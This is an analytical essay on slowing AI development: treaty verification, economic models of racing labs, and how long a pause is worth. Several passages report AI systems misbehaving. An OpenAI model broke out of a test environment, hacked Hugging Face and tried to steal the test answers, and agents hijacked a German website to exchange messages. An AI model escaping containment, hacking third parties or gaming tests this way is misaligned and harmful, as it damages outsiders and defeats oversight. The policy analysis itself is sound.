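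Time is the other difficulty. Scher and colleagues judged that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it in 2025, but warned that progress in AI could undermine it. They wanted AI development to stop before anyone trained a system that could substantially automate AI research. After that, states would have to control the running of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which requires more intrusive inspections. Given METR's findings about Anthropic in late 2026, those controls and inspections may already be necessary. If states build confidence slowly, the agreement they reach could be designed for outdated technology.

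### US–China contacts in 2026

Governments have taken up parts of the first two stages without committing to the rest. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

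Days later, President Trump and President Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the governments also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November.

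By mid-November, public statements still did not say who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. Without a threshold for alerts, a government could keep quiet about an escaped AI system and say the incident wasn't serious enough to report.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement resembles the declarations in stage 1, but it restricts how armies use AI and doesn't slow its development. At the same meeting, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain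 AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. These controls help verification by keeping some chips within reach of American monitoring, but they also encourage China to make its own. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips they could still legally buy while they tried to build a domestic supply, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If they succeed, the US will learn much less from its sales records about how many chips China has.

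The United States and China are each building their own group of partners. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains with 24 signatories, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese project whose founding agreement 29 countries have signed. Under Pax Silica, the US government plans a pilot with Panama's ports and customs to record where shipments of chips and other goods come from. The pilot is meant to speed up trade, but its records could also help a future inspector. China would first have to trust records from a system it doesn't run.

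Tanner and colleagues also cite a UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. An agreement between the two countries would therefore cover most of that computing power. But the United States would give up more under a limit on computing power, which may partly explain why Xi is keener on coordination than Trump is. Xi's support for safety talks is weak evidence that China would admit foreign inspectors.

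### Is the bottleneck will or verification?

Carlsmith calls widespread political will the "first and most central bottleneck" to serious restraint. The off-switch agenda likewise calls winning over decision makers the most difficult hurdle. If that is right, better ways to inspect chips may change little, because leaders who don't want an agreement won't use them. But Carlsmith also notes that people are less likely to set up a regime if they can foresee that it will fail. So a government that seems to lack the will may actually expect its rival to cheat.

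The stag hunt shows when verification could create the will to slow down. Suppose a government believes AI is dangerous but sees only a 30% chance that its rival will hold back. With the values used earlier, it rushes. If inspections raise its estimate to 60%, it holds back, even though its view of AI hasn't changed.

In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance alone isn't enough, because a country gains by cheating on a rival that keeps its word. If a rival-led world is worth 0 to the country, cheating is worth 0.50 and mutual restraint 0.45. Now suppose the rival responds to any violation it detects by rushing too, early enough to have an even chance of finishing first. The cheating country then gets only 0.25 if caught, so cheating is worth less than restraint if the chance of detection is above 20%. Imperfect verification could work here if the response to violations is credible.

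Verification makes no difference to a government that puts the risk at 2%, because such a government would rush even if it were certain that its rival was holding back.

The public evidence from 2026 suggests that, at least in Washington, lack of will is for now a more serious obstacle than fear of cheating. Trump objected to global rules because they could constrain AI, not because China would break them, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An alert channel needs hardly any verification, yet two months after agreeing to one, the governments had not publicly explained how it would work. Leaders don't always give their real reasons in public, though, and fear of cheating may matter more in private.

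Verification research need not wait until both governments want an agreement. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they will want one within some period, and a 30% chance that adequate verification will be ready if they do. The chance of a working agreement is then 3%, and doubling either figure raises it to 6%. It is therefore better to work on whichever figure is easier to double, which may not be the lower one.

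Timing is another reason to start early. Carlsmith expects that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and a disaster could change it in weeks. Engineers can't develop and test a tamper-resistant chip that fast. If leaders decided to act before such chips existed, they would have to rely on inspectors in each other's data centres, the kind of access rival governments are least willing to grant.

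## What is safety research worth without restraint, and restraint without safety research?

An agreement to slow down gives safety researchers more time, but the value of that time depends on how much they can learn in it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Gan, puts both subgoals into one model. The model covers a "takeoff", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, companies divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers.

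### Two sources of danger

Let F be the capability of the most advanced system, rising from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and let S be the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard λ is the monthly rate at which a catastrophic loss of control occurs, given that it has not happened yet:

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

h(F) is the *state hazard*, the danger of having a system of that capability in use. It builds up over time because each month gives the system more chances to do harm. k(F) is the *step hazard*, the danger of building a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances, so the equation multiplies it by the speed of progress. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both hazards, and each increase of about 0.69 in S halves them.

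Adding up λ over the whole takeoff gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). When H is 1.39, that probability is 75%.

Suppose researchers learn nothing, so S stays at zero, and development slows to half its speed. The monthly step hazard halves, but the takeoff lasts twice as long, so the total step hazard stays the same. The total state hazard doubles, because every system is in use twice as long before a better one replaces it. Slowing down therefore makes a catastrophe more likely. Only a permanent halt would avoid the later steps.

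If researchers do learn, each month of their work lowers all later hazard. In Gan's baseline, a year of ordinary safety research cuts later hazard to 36% of what it would have been. A 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff adds about 0.02 to the total hazard, because the first systems are the least dangerous, but research during the pause cuts the remaining hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%. If researchers did no safety work during the same pause, the probability would rise slightly, to about 76%.

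Delay is worthwhile when it lets researchers prepare for a greater danger ahead, so learning alone is not enough to justify it. If a weak system were as dangerous as a strong one and building new systems carried no risk, a slowdown would only add months of exposure to danger, however much researchers learned.

### Complements, then substitutes

The table shows how the 12-month pause affects risk as safety research becomes more productive. The first row comes from setting productivity to zero in Gan's equation, and the other risks are Gan's own figures.

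| Productivity of safety research (baseline = 1) | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause | Percentage points removed by the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 85.7% | 60.0% | 25.7 |
| 1 | 75.0% | 40.0% | 35.0 |
| 1.25 | 63.0% | 25.1% | 37.9 |
| 1.5 | 51.1% | 15.3% | 35.8 |
| 2 | 31.6% | 5.8% | 25.8 |

Better safety research makes the pause more valuable until research productivity reaches about 1.25 times the baseline, so up to that point the two are complements. Beyond it they become substitutes, because research removes so much risk even without a pause that less is left for the pause to remove.

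The sizes of these effects depend on a judgment, because Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would produce the 40% figure. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which guessed what would happen if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and government capped that risk.

The model also assumes that lessons from weak systems protect people equally well from strong ones. Doubt about this is one of the main arguments for moving fast. If the lessons carry over badly, an early pause is worth less than the table suggests. Delay also looks better in the model because it assumes that, over the takeoff, better AI makes capability research ten times as fast for the same computing power but gives safety research no such boost. If automated alignment research works well, better AI would provide some of the learning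 that comes only from extra months in the model.

### Using a year well

How developers use a delay can matter as much as its length. If three companies all slow down under a common rule that allows at most 12 months of delay, and keep using 5% of their computing power for safety, the probability of catastrophe is 47%. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses a closely related model of a single company to examine a different way to use the year. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development schedule a year late, and puts any computing power the schedule doesn't need into safety.

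This is possible because computing power keeps growing while the company waits. It quadruples in a year, so capability research that would have taken half of the company's computing power now takes an eighth. The probability of catastrophe falls to 8%, even with safety research somewhat less productive than in the baseline. Customers lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, or 13% of the value over five years. A company with investors to satisfy would be unlikely to wait voluntarily.

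A regulator might want to promise both a cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay. In Gan's example, safety knowledge has to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous, which takes at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety research at baseline productivity. If development may last no more than 30 months, the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the baseline. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a regulator could make both promises and learn too late that no policy could have kept them.

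### Why companies race

The formal study of this problem began with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, each team has some skill at building AI and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and a disaster is more likely the less safety that team kept. The incentive to cut corners grows with "enmity", which measures how bad a rival's success would be compared with a disaster. If two teams know nobody's skill, not even their own, skill matters about as much as cutting corners, and each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%, and with two teams and half the enmity it is zero. If the two hostile teams learn each other's skill, the risk rises to 67%, because a team with a small lead could lose it by being careful. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in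 *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extended the model and found that a promise to share the winner's profits reduces the danger, since losing is then less bad.

Gan's model adds time and learning. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them, and finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. A company accepts one more month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard H by at least 0.083, whereas a reduction of 0.0025 would justify the delay for the industry as a whole.

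Most of the gap arises because each company can raise its chance of winning the prize by getting ahead of the others, even though none gains on the others when all speed up together. The rest arises because each of three companies counts only a third of the danger it creates.

All the results below keep safety research at 5% of computing power.

| Arrangement | Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
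|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One company's restraint reduces risk far less than a common rule does. If one of the three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule's. If the prize were smaller, rivals might even speed up in response to a modest slowdown.

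Giving safety more computing power helps, but it can't replace restraint. If every company must use 25% of its computing power for safety while the race continues, the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall to about 46% if the companies kept capability research at 50%, but the extra safety makes speed less dangerous, so they raise that share to 75%. That leaves nothing for customers, which no real company would accept. Under a common rule with the same 25% for safety, the risk is 4.1%.

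Measured by the percentage points of risk removed, extra safety spending and a common rule are substitutes in these figures, not complements. Raising safety spending from 5% to 25% removes 21 percentage points of risk in a race but less than 2 under the common rule, where the risk was already 5.8%. Restraint is useless if researchers learn nothing, but if they learn at a reasonable rate, a takeoff of nearly six years can give them enough time to make up for a small budget.

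Gan also applies the model to the voluntary White House Accord and concludes that it won't slow the race, because each company can still choose its own speed and gains as much as before from going faster. The Accord's audits could reduce the risk by getting companies to do more safety work, but Gan uses the 53.6% figure to show how limited that effect would be. But the model does not measure how well the Accord's monitoring works. If monitoring caught an escaping system in time, it would lower the hazard directly.

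In the model, only a common rule or complete openness slows the race. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would choose the same pace as under the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who would also read the findings. The model also leaves out people who would use the findings to do harm.

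### How much depends on the inputs

The 75% risk and the 18 months are inputs to the model, taken from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. From these inputs, the model estimates how differently the same companies would behave under a common rule.

Gan repeated the analysis assuming a 25% risk at full speed. The common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so coordination removes 21 percentage points of risk, compared with 69 in the baseline. The prize for speed also accounts for less of the gap between racing and coordination. Removing it, while each company still counts only its own share of the danger, closes 69% of the gap, down from 91% in the baseline.

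Under some assumptions the model can't reproduce a race in which companies spend half their computing power on capability research:

- **Low risk.** If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, companies go faster than that even with no prize, simply because they prefer to arrive sooner.
- **A short takeoff.** If it lasts less than about 13 months, a company facing rivals at 50% does better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can.
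- **Weak safety research.** The same failure occurs if a 12-month pause would leave the risk above about 49%.
- **Danger mainly from existing systems.** If state hazard makes up more than about 79% of the total, moving quickly avoids too much exposure.

The first is the most troubling. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. The surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but many researchers may hold beliefs under which this version of the model doesn't work.

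The common rule's 69-month delay also reflects what the model leaves out. The rule maximises the companies' joint payoff, with future profits discounted at 3% a year, and doesn't count what customers lose or the people who die before AI could have helped them. It also assumes that no company outside the rule catches up. The common rule's 47% with delay limited to 12 months is probably a better guide to what a country with a foreign rival could achieve by slowing down alone.

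### How people behave in a race

The companies in Gan's model calculate their best response to one another, which real people may not do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants play rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and paid more straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

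The player who had gone further won a large prize, but could lose everything if they had taken risks. The chance of losing everything rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338.

The results did not support either of the predictions they had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a player's general taste for risk did not predict the choice. (Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe more often.)

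In exploratory analysis, players were clearly more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player in an average race position who had just chosen Safe, the odds were roughly 1.8 times as high. The exploratory evidence about falling behind is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe than those who were ahead. This result was only just statistically significant when the analysis accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048), and it was not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). It also did not hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe.

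The experiment therefore provides some evidence that carelessness spreads between competitors, but only weak evidence that the losing competitor starts it. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the patterns don't establish cause and effect. Their players also risked only their own winnings, whereas in Gan's model one company's failure ruins all of them, so each has at least some reason to want its rivals to be careful.

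### How long is a delay worth its cost?

Slowing AI also postpones whatever good it would do. Carlsmith compares the benefit of delay with two background risks. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith puts the risk of a catastrophe that permanently ruins civilisation, from causes other than AI, at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by enough, with the threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks delay could quite easily meet that threshold for years, though perhaps not for decades.

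For example, suppose that the risk from AI is 20% and that each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first year of delay removes 2 percentage points, and each later year removes less. Extending the delay saves more lives than it loses for the first ten years. If the measure is instead the danger to civilisation, extending it is worthwhile for 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is just under 1%. Without safety research, even the first year of delay does more harm than good. The answer also changes if the world becomes more dangerous during the delay, for instance because weaker AI helps people make biological weapons.

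Delay therefore needs to keep producing results. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who would continue a pause at a risk of 1% or less without asking how quickly that risk is falling. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) makes a similar comparison for humanity as a whole. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

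In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for much shorter delays. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. On these numbers, launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone. But this compares launching now only with never launching, and waiting for a safer moment may be better than either.

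Bostrom's basic formula for the best delay in years is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

where p₀ is the risk of a launch today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, or one death per 40 years of life. Carlsmith suspects this is much too high. The table applies the formula to an initial risk of 20%, using each of the two death rates.

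| Share of remaining AI risk removed each year | Best delay at 2.5% (Bostrom) | Best delay at 0.75% (Carlsmith) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The second row shows how much the death rate can matter. Carlsmith's figure seems better for short delays, because most people alive today are far from old age and only about 0.75% of them will die in the coming year. Over several decades these people grow old, so Bostrom's average becomes more reasonable.

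Both columns also show the pattern from Gan's model, in which delay is worth most when safety research advances at a moderate pace. If researchers learn almost nothing, waiting only leads to more deaths, and if they learn very quickly, they soon finish the useful work.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also counts only the interests of existing people. Carlsmith considers it a glaring omission to ignore future generations, whose interests would usually justify a longer wait. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote its result as a general case for acceleration. The reply was that the interests of existing people may be just one part of a more complex moral view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances.

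Bostrom's advice is to develop a highly capable system quickly but deploy it slowly, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a fuller version of his model, safety research advances fastest just after developers have built the system and before they deploy it, because they can then study the system itself. The best pause at that point is often a few months or a few years, though Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

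Gan's baseline favors pausing much earlier than Bostrom's model does. A month's pause at the start of the takeoff adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk, while a month's pause at the end, with the strongest system in use, would by itself carry a 44% chance of catastrophe. In Bostrom's model, AI poses a risk only once developers launch the system, so delaying the launch creates no danger from the system itself. Late pauses look good only if developers can contain such a system while they study it, and much weaker models escaped at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

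## Can progress on one subgoal set another back?

If visible AI failures prompt more safety effort, work that prevents them might reduce that effort. In July 2026, it came to light that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off the model's safeguards to test how well it could exploit software flaws, and the model was trying to steal the answers to the test (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). The immediate damage was limited, according to Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, but the incident made companies and politicians pay much more attention to loss of control.

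### Safety work that removes the warning signs

According to an argument that circulated in the AI safety community after the incident, companies fund safety work because it protects their reputation and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation. A company spends money on safety until another dollar there would earn it no more than another dollar spent on AI capability. Suppose it reaches this point at 100 units of safety work. If a charity provides 20 units that the company would otherwise have paid for, the company pays for only 80. The total is still 100, and the company can spend what it saved on capability.

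Governments and the public may respond to danger in a similar way:

1. Visible failures make people more aware of the danger.
2. Companies do more safety work, and governments pass rules that require it.
3. Fewer failures occur.
4. People become less worried, and the effort falls again.

Over time, people put as much effort into safety as seems adequate given the failures they see. Outside safety work that prevents visible failures may therefore only replace work that companies and governments would have done anyway, just as a second heater does little for a room with a thermostat because the first one switches off sooner. That level of effort may also be far too low to be safe, because nobody sees a reason to worry about an AI system that hides its aims.

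The argument doesn't apply to work that leaves the number of visible failures unchanged, such as ambitious alignment research aimed at systems far more capable than today's, or research on how to verify a treaty. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for either, so a charity that does so increases the total amount of this research.

Some people go further and argue that preventing failures can do harm. While AI systems are too weak to take over, a serious but contained incident might persuade governments to sign a treaty. Once AI systems are strong enough, the next failure could be a takeover. On this view, companies should delay some controls that contain misbehaving AI until the systems are capable enough to need them.

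How much outside work cancels out depends on how strongly others respond. Let D be the number of failures people would see if nobody did any safety work, let x be the work that outsiders do, and let E be the work that companies and governments do. Suppose that each unit prevents one failure, and that companies and governments do k units for every failure that still occurs. Then

$$E = k(D - E - x), \qquad E + x = \frac{kD + x}{1+k}.$$

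One more unit of outside work raises the total by 1/(1 + k), which is half a unit if k is 1 and a fifth of a unit if k is 4. The extra work would cancel out completely only if companies and governments kept adjusting their effort until failures returned to a level they tolerate.

### How strongly did Washington respond?

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, members of the House unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to Liu (2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).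 At that hearing, Josh Hawley suggested that developers should have to pay for the damage their systems cause. A liability rule like this would increase the amount of safety spending that is commercially worthwhile for a company.

Other evidence suggests a weaker response. In early September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) found politicians busy with other things and the Senate still in recess. Senators were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill by then, but *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) cites a report that its main motivation was a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. OpenAI also asked Congress that month for mandatory testing and incident reporting, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The request is poor evidence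 that OpenAI had changed its position, because the company had already proposed compulsory evaluations in June, before the incident became public.

Some warning signs do not reach the government in time. In May, OpenAI agents hacked a German website and used it to exchange messages. Irwin cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew about this weeks before the public did.

This record gives little support to the idea of letting failures happen. That idea depends on governments responding strongly enough to sign a treaty, and so far an incident has produced only bills, letters and a hearing. Companies may have responded more strongly, though nobody has measured by how much, and if they did, some outside work is still redundant. The idea also assumes that people will know when AI has become able to take over. If they misjudge this, they could allow a failure as a warning and then be unable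 to contain it. Even a contained failure has victims, and Booth points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

Failed escape attempts are a safer source of warning. A company that catches a model trying to escape has useful evidence of danger, even though the model has harmed nobody. If the law requires companies to report such attempts, better containment no longer hides the problem from governments. The German case shows why voluntary reporting may not be enough.

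### Safer methods that invite more risk

A driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation, and a developer could respond to better safety methods in the same way. Suppose a developer chooses a capability level C, and other people have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The developer values a catastrophe at 0, a world without its AI at 1, and a world with safe AI at 1 + C. It therefore chooses C to maximise

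$$(1 + C)\,e^{-C/S},$$

which gives C = S − 1 when S is above 1. The table compares a developer that can go as far as it likes with one that can't go above a capability of 3.

| Safety work by others | Capability chosen without a limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
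| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

At first the developer builds nothing because AI is too dangerous. Better safety methods make AI worth building, but without a limit on capability, the developer uses each safety improvement to build more capable AI, and catastrophe becomes more likely. Capability restraint can stop safety work from backfiring in this way, because once the developer reaches the limit, more safety work makes catastrophe less likely.

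These numbers are invented, and the effect depends on how much the developer was holding back. A company that already builds the most capable AI it can has no room to speed up when its safety methods improve. The leading companies today seem closer to this position, so current safety work would be less likely to backfire. In Gan's model of a race, companies that had to spend more on safety sped up in response, but this cancelled only part of the benefit.

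### When cheaper computing power helps

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied a related question: does cheaper computing power make AI development safer? In their model, companies compete for a prize and divide the computing power they buy between performance and safety. A company with higher performance is more likely to win, but a disaster harms everyone. The performance p of a company's system, and its odds s of not causing a disaster, are

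$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta},$$

where X_p and X_s are the computing power it spends on each. The exponents β and α measure how much extra computing power improves performance and safety. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. This is one way to describe the "safety tax", the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one.

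For two identical companies, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a company has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 9. It then puts four times as much computing power into both safety and performance, which doubles its performance. If θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise to 12.7, a chance of about 93%. If θ is 2, they fall to 4.5, or about 82%, because the extra computing power for safety doesn't make up for how much harder the more capable system is to make safe.

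A government could also subsidise one company and not the others. The effect depends on which company it picks and how large the subsidy is:

- **A very large subsidy.** The risk of disaster can fall almost to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can afford to concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy to the same company may raise the risk.
- **The more productive company.** Helping it is better than helping the company behind when the safety tax is high, because a larger lead takes some pressure off it. If the tax is very high, a moderate subsidy to anyone does harm.
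- **The more cautious company.** Helping it is better than helping its rival if the rival thinks safety is almost trivial and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the two companies' views are closer, the same subsidy often makes development less safe.

The most surprising result is that it can be better to subsidise the less cautious company, if being more cautious means fearing a disaster more. A company that falls behind is tempted to cut corners, and the less cautious company is more likely to do so. With a subsidy, it doesn't need to cut as many corners, and its more cautious rival won't lower its own standards much to catch up.

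The very large subsidy would give one company control of the most powerful AI, a drawback the model leaves out. Jensen and colleagues also assume a prize of fixed size. If more capable AI is worth more, the favoured company might keep pushing ahead after its rivals have dropped out. They checked their results by solving the model for many sets of numbers, not by a general proof, and the model has no successive rounds in which companies could learn. To use the model, a government would need to estimate θ for the most dangerous systems, which is much harder than finding a price for computing power.

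### Research that brings the release date forward

Even a company with no competitors may release AI sooner because of safety research. A cleaning robot that sometimes injures babies will not sell. When researchers fix the problem, the robot becomes safer and the company can sell it. Some safety researchers therefore argue that work on making AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions, or on learning what users want, does little to prevent a catastrophe. Companies need this work anyway, and it lets them release powerful systems earlier.

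Suppose a company will release a system once it is 99% reliable, and outside research lets it reach that figure in June instead of December. Customers get an equally reliable system six months earlier, which leaves governments six months less to prepare. But companies don't have to use a fixed threshold. They may weigh reliability against speed and cost, and release a somewhat more reliable system somewhat earlier, in which case the research adds some safety.

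The argument is stronger if the worst failures arrive suddenly. Research that fixes small problems could then make AI look safe enough to release while leaving the fatal problem in place. If danger grows gradually, fixing current failures probably also makes later ones less severe. Developers can't easily tell in advance which will happen.

People who make this argument still tend to favour some safety research, namely work that helps outsiders understand AI systems and hold companies accountable. Such research can also make regulation easier to pass, because once researchers have published a way to comply with a rule, companies can't resist it by saying that nobody knows how. Research that is more theoretical is less likely to duplicate what companies do, though it could still help make a dangerous system marketable.

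### What restraint can cost

Carlsmith supports capability restraint, but his main worry about it is that it could concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator can approve a technology without controlling it. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers can still compete. Rival states have no such neutral body. They might merge their AI projects, or one country might use military dominance to enforce limits on the others. In either case, the same people could both decide what AI others may build and control the most powerful AI.

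An unrestrained race can concentrate power as well, since the winner may gain a decisive advantage. Restraint might give countries time to strengthen their checks on power before that happens. Carlsmith also suggests ways to make an international regime harder to abuse, such as dividing oversight among independent bodies and setting an end date for its powers. A company that drops out of the race on its own creates much less risk of concentrating power, though it also does less to stop the race.

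Restraint by some AI developers can also help those that keep going. Liu reports that senators at the September hearing split over whether slowing AI would hand China the lead. Carlsmith thinks safety advocates have often been too reluctant to admit that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. A rule halting AI development would in principle preserve the democracies' lead if everyone followed it, but not if only democracies did.

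Even a small project might eventually catch up with a leader that pauses. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, with fewer people working on AI and less computing power for experiments, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Losing a lead matters more for safety if the rival is less careful. If both are equally careful, losing the lead mainly affects who holds power if things go well.

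A pause on large training runs can also lead to a sudden jump in progress when it ends. Suppose the pause lasts two years, but chip production and algorithm research continue. If a company's computing power quadruples each year, the company will have 16 times as much when the pause ends. Algorithms that improve at the rate above would make each unit of computing power eight times as useful. The first training run after the pause could then be equivalent to one 128 times as large as the last run before it. Developers would make all at once the progress they might otherwise have made in many smaller steps, so they would have fewer chances to find mistakes while the stakes were moderate.

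The jump would be smaller if the pause discouraged companies from buying chips, or if the rules also limited chip production. A regulator could also raise the limit gradually, doubling the permitted size seven times to get from 1 to 128 and requiring tests after each step. This resembles the regime Carlsmith prefers, in which developers must meet safety standards at every new level instead of waiting for a single pause to end. Such a regime would still need public support, and Carlsmith warns that badly designed restraint could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

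### Openness and secrecy

The Hugging Face incident also revived a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to ban these models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not.

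Open weights let outside researchers examine a model without its developer's permission. They also help people defend their software. Willison argues that unequal access to the best models is making software harder to secure. The test that OpenAI was running, which contains 898 tasks based on real software flaws, shows how much better those models can be. In results its designers published in May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, while most other systems solved fewer than 15. A defender who can use only a weaker model may miss flaws that an attacker with a stronger one would find.

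But attackers can download an open model too, and can sometimes remove its safeguards, and the developer can't realistically recall it. Perrigo reports that open models are widely thought to be three to six months behind the best closed ones, so keeping a model closed may delay attackers by only a few months. That delay is still valuable if developers give trusted defenders early access and the defenders have time to fix what they find.

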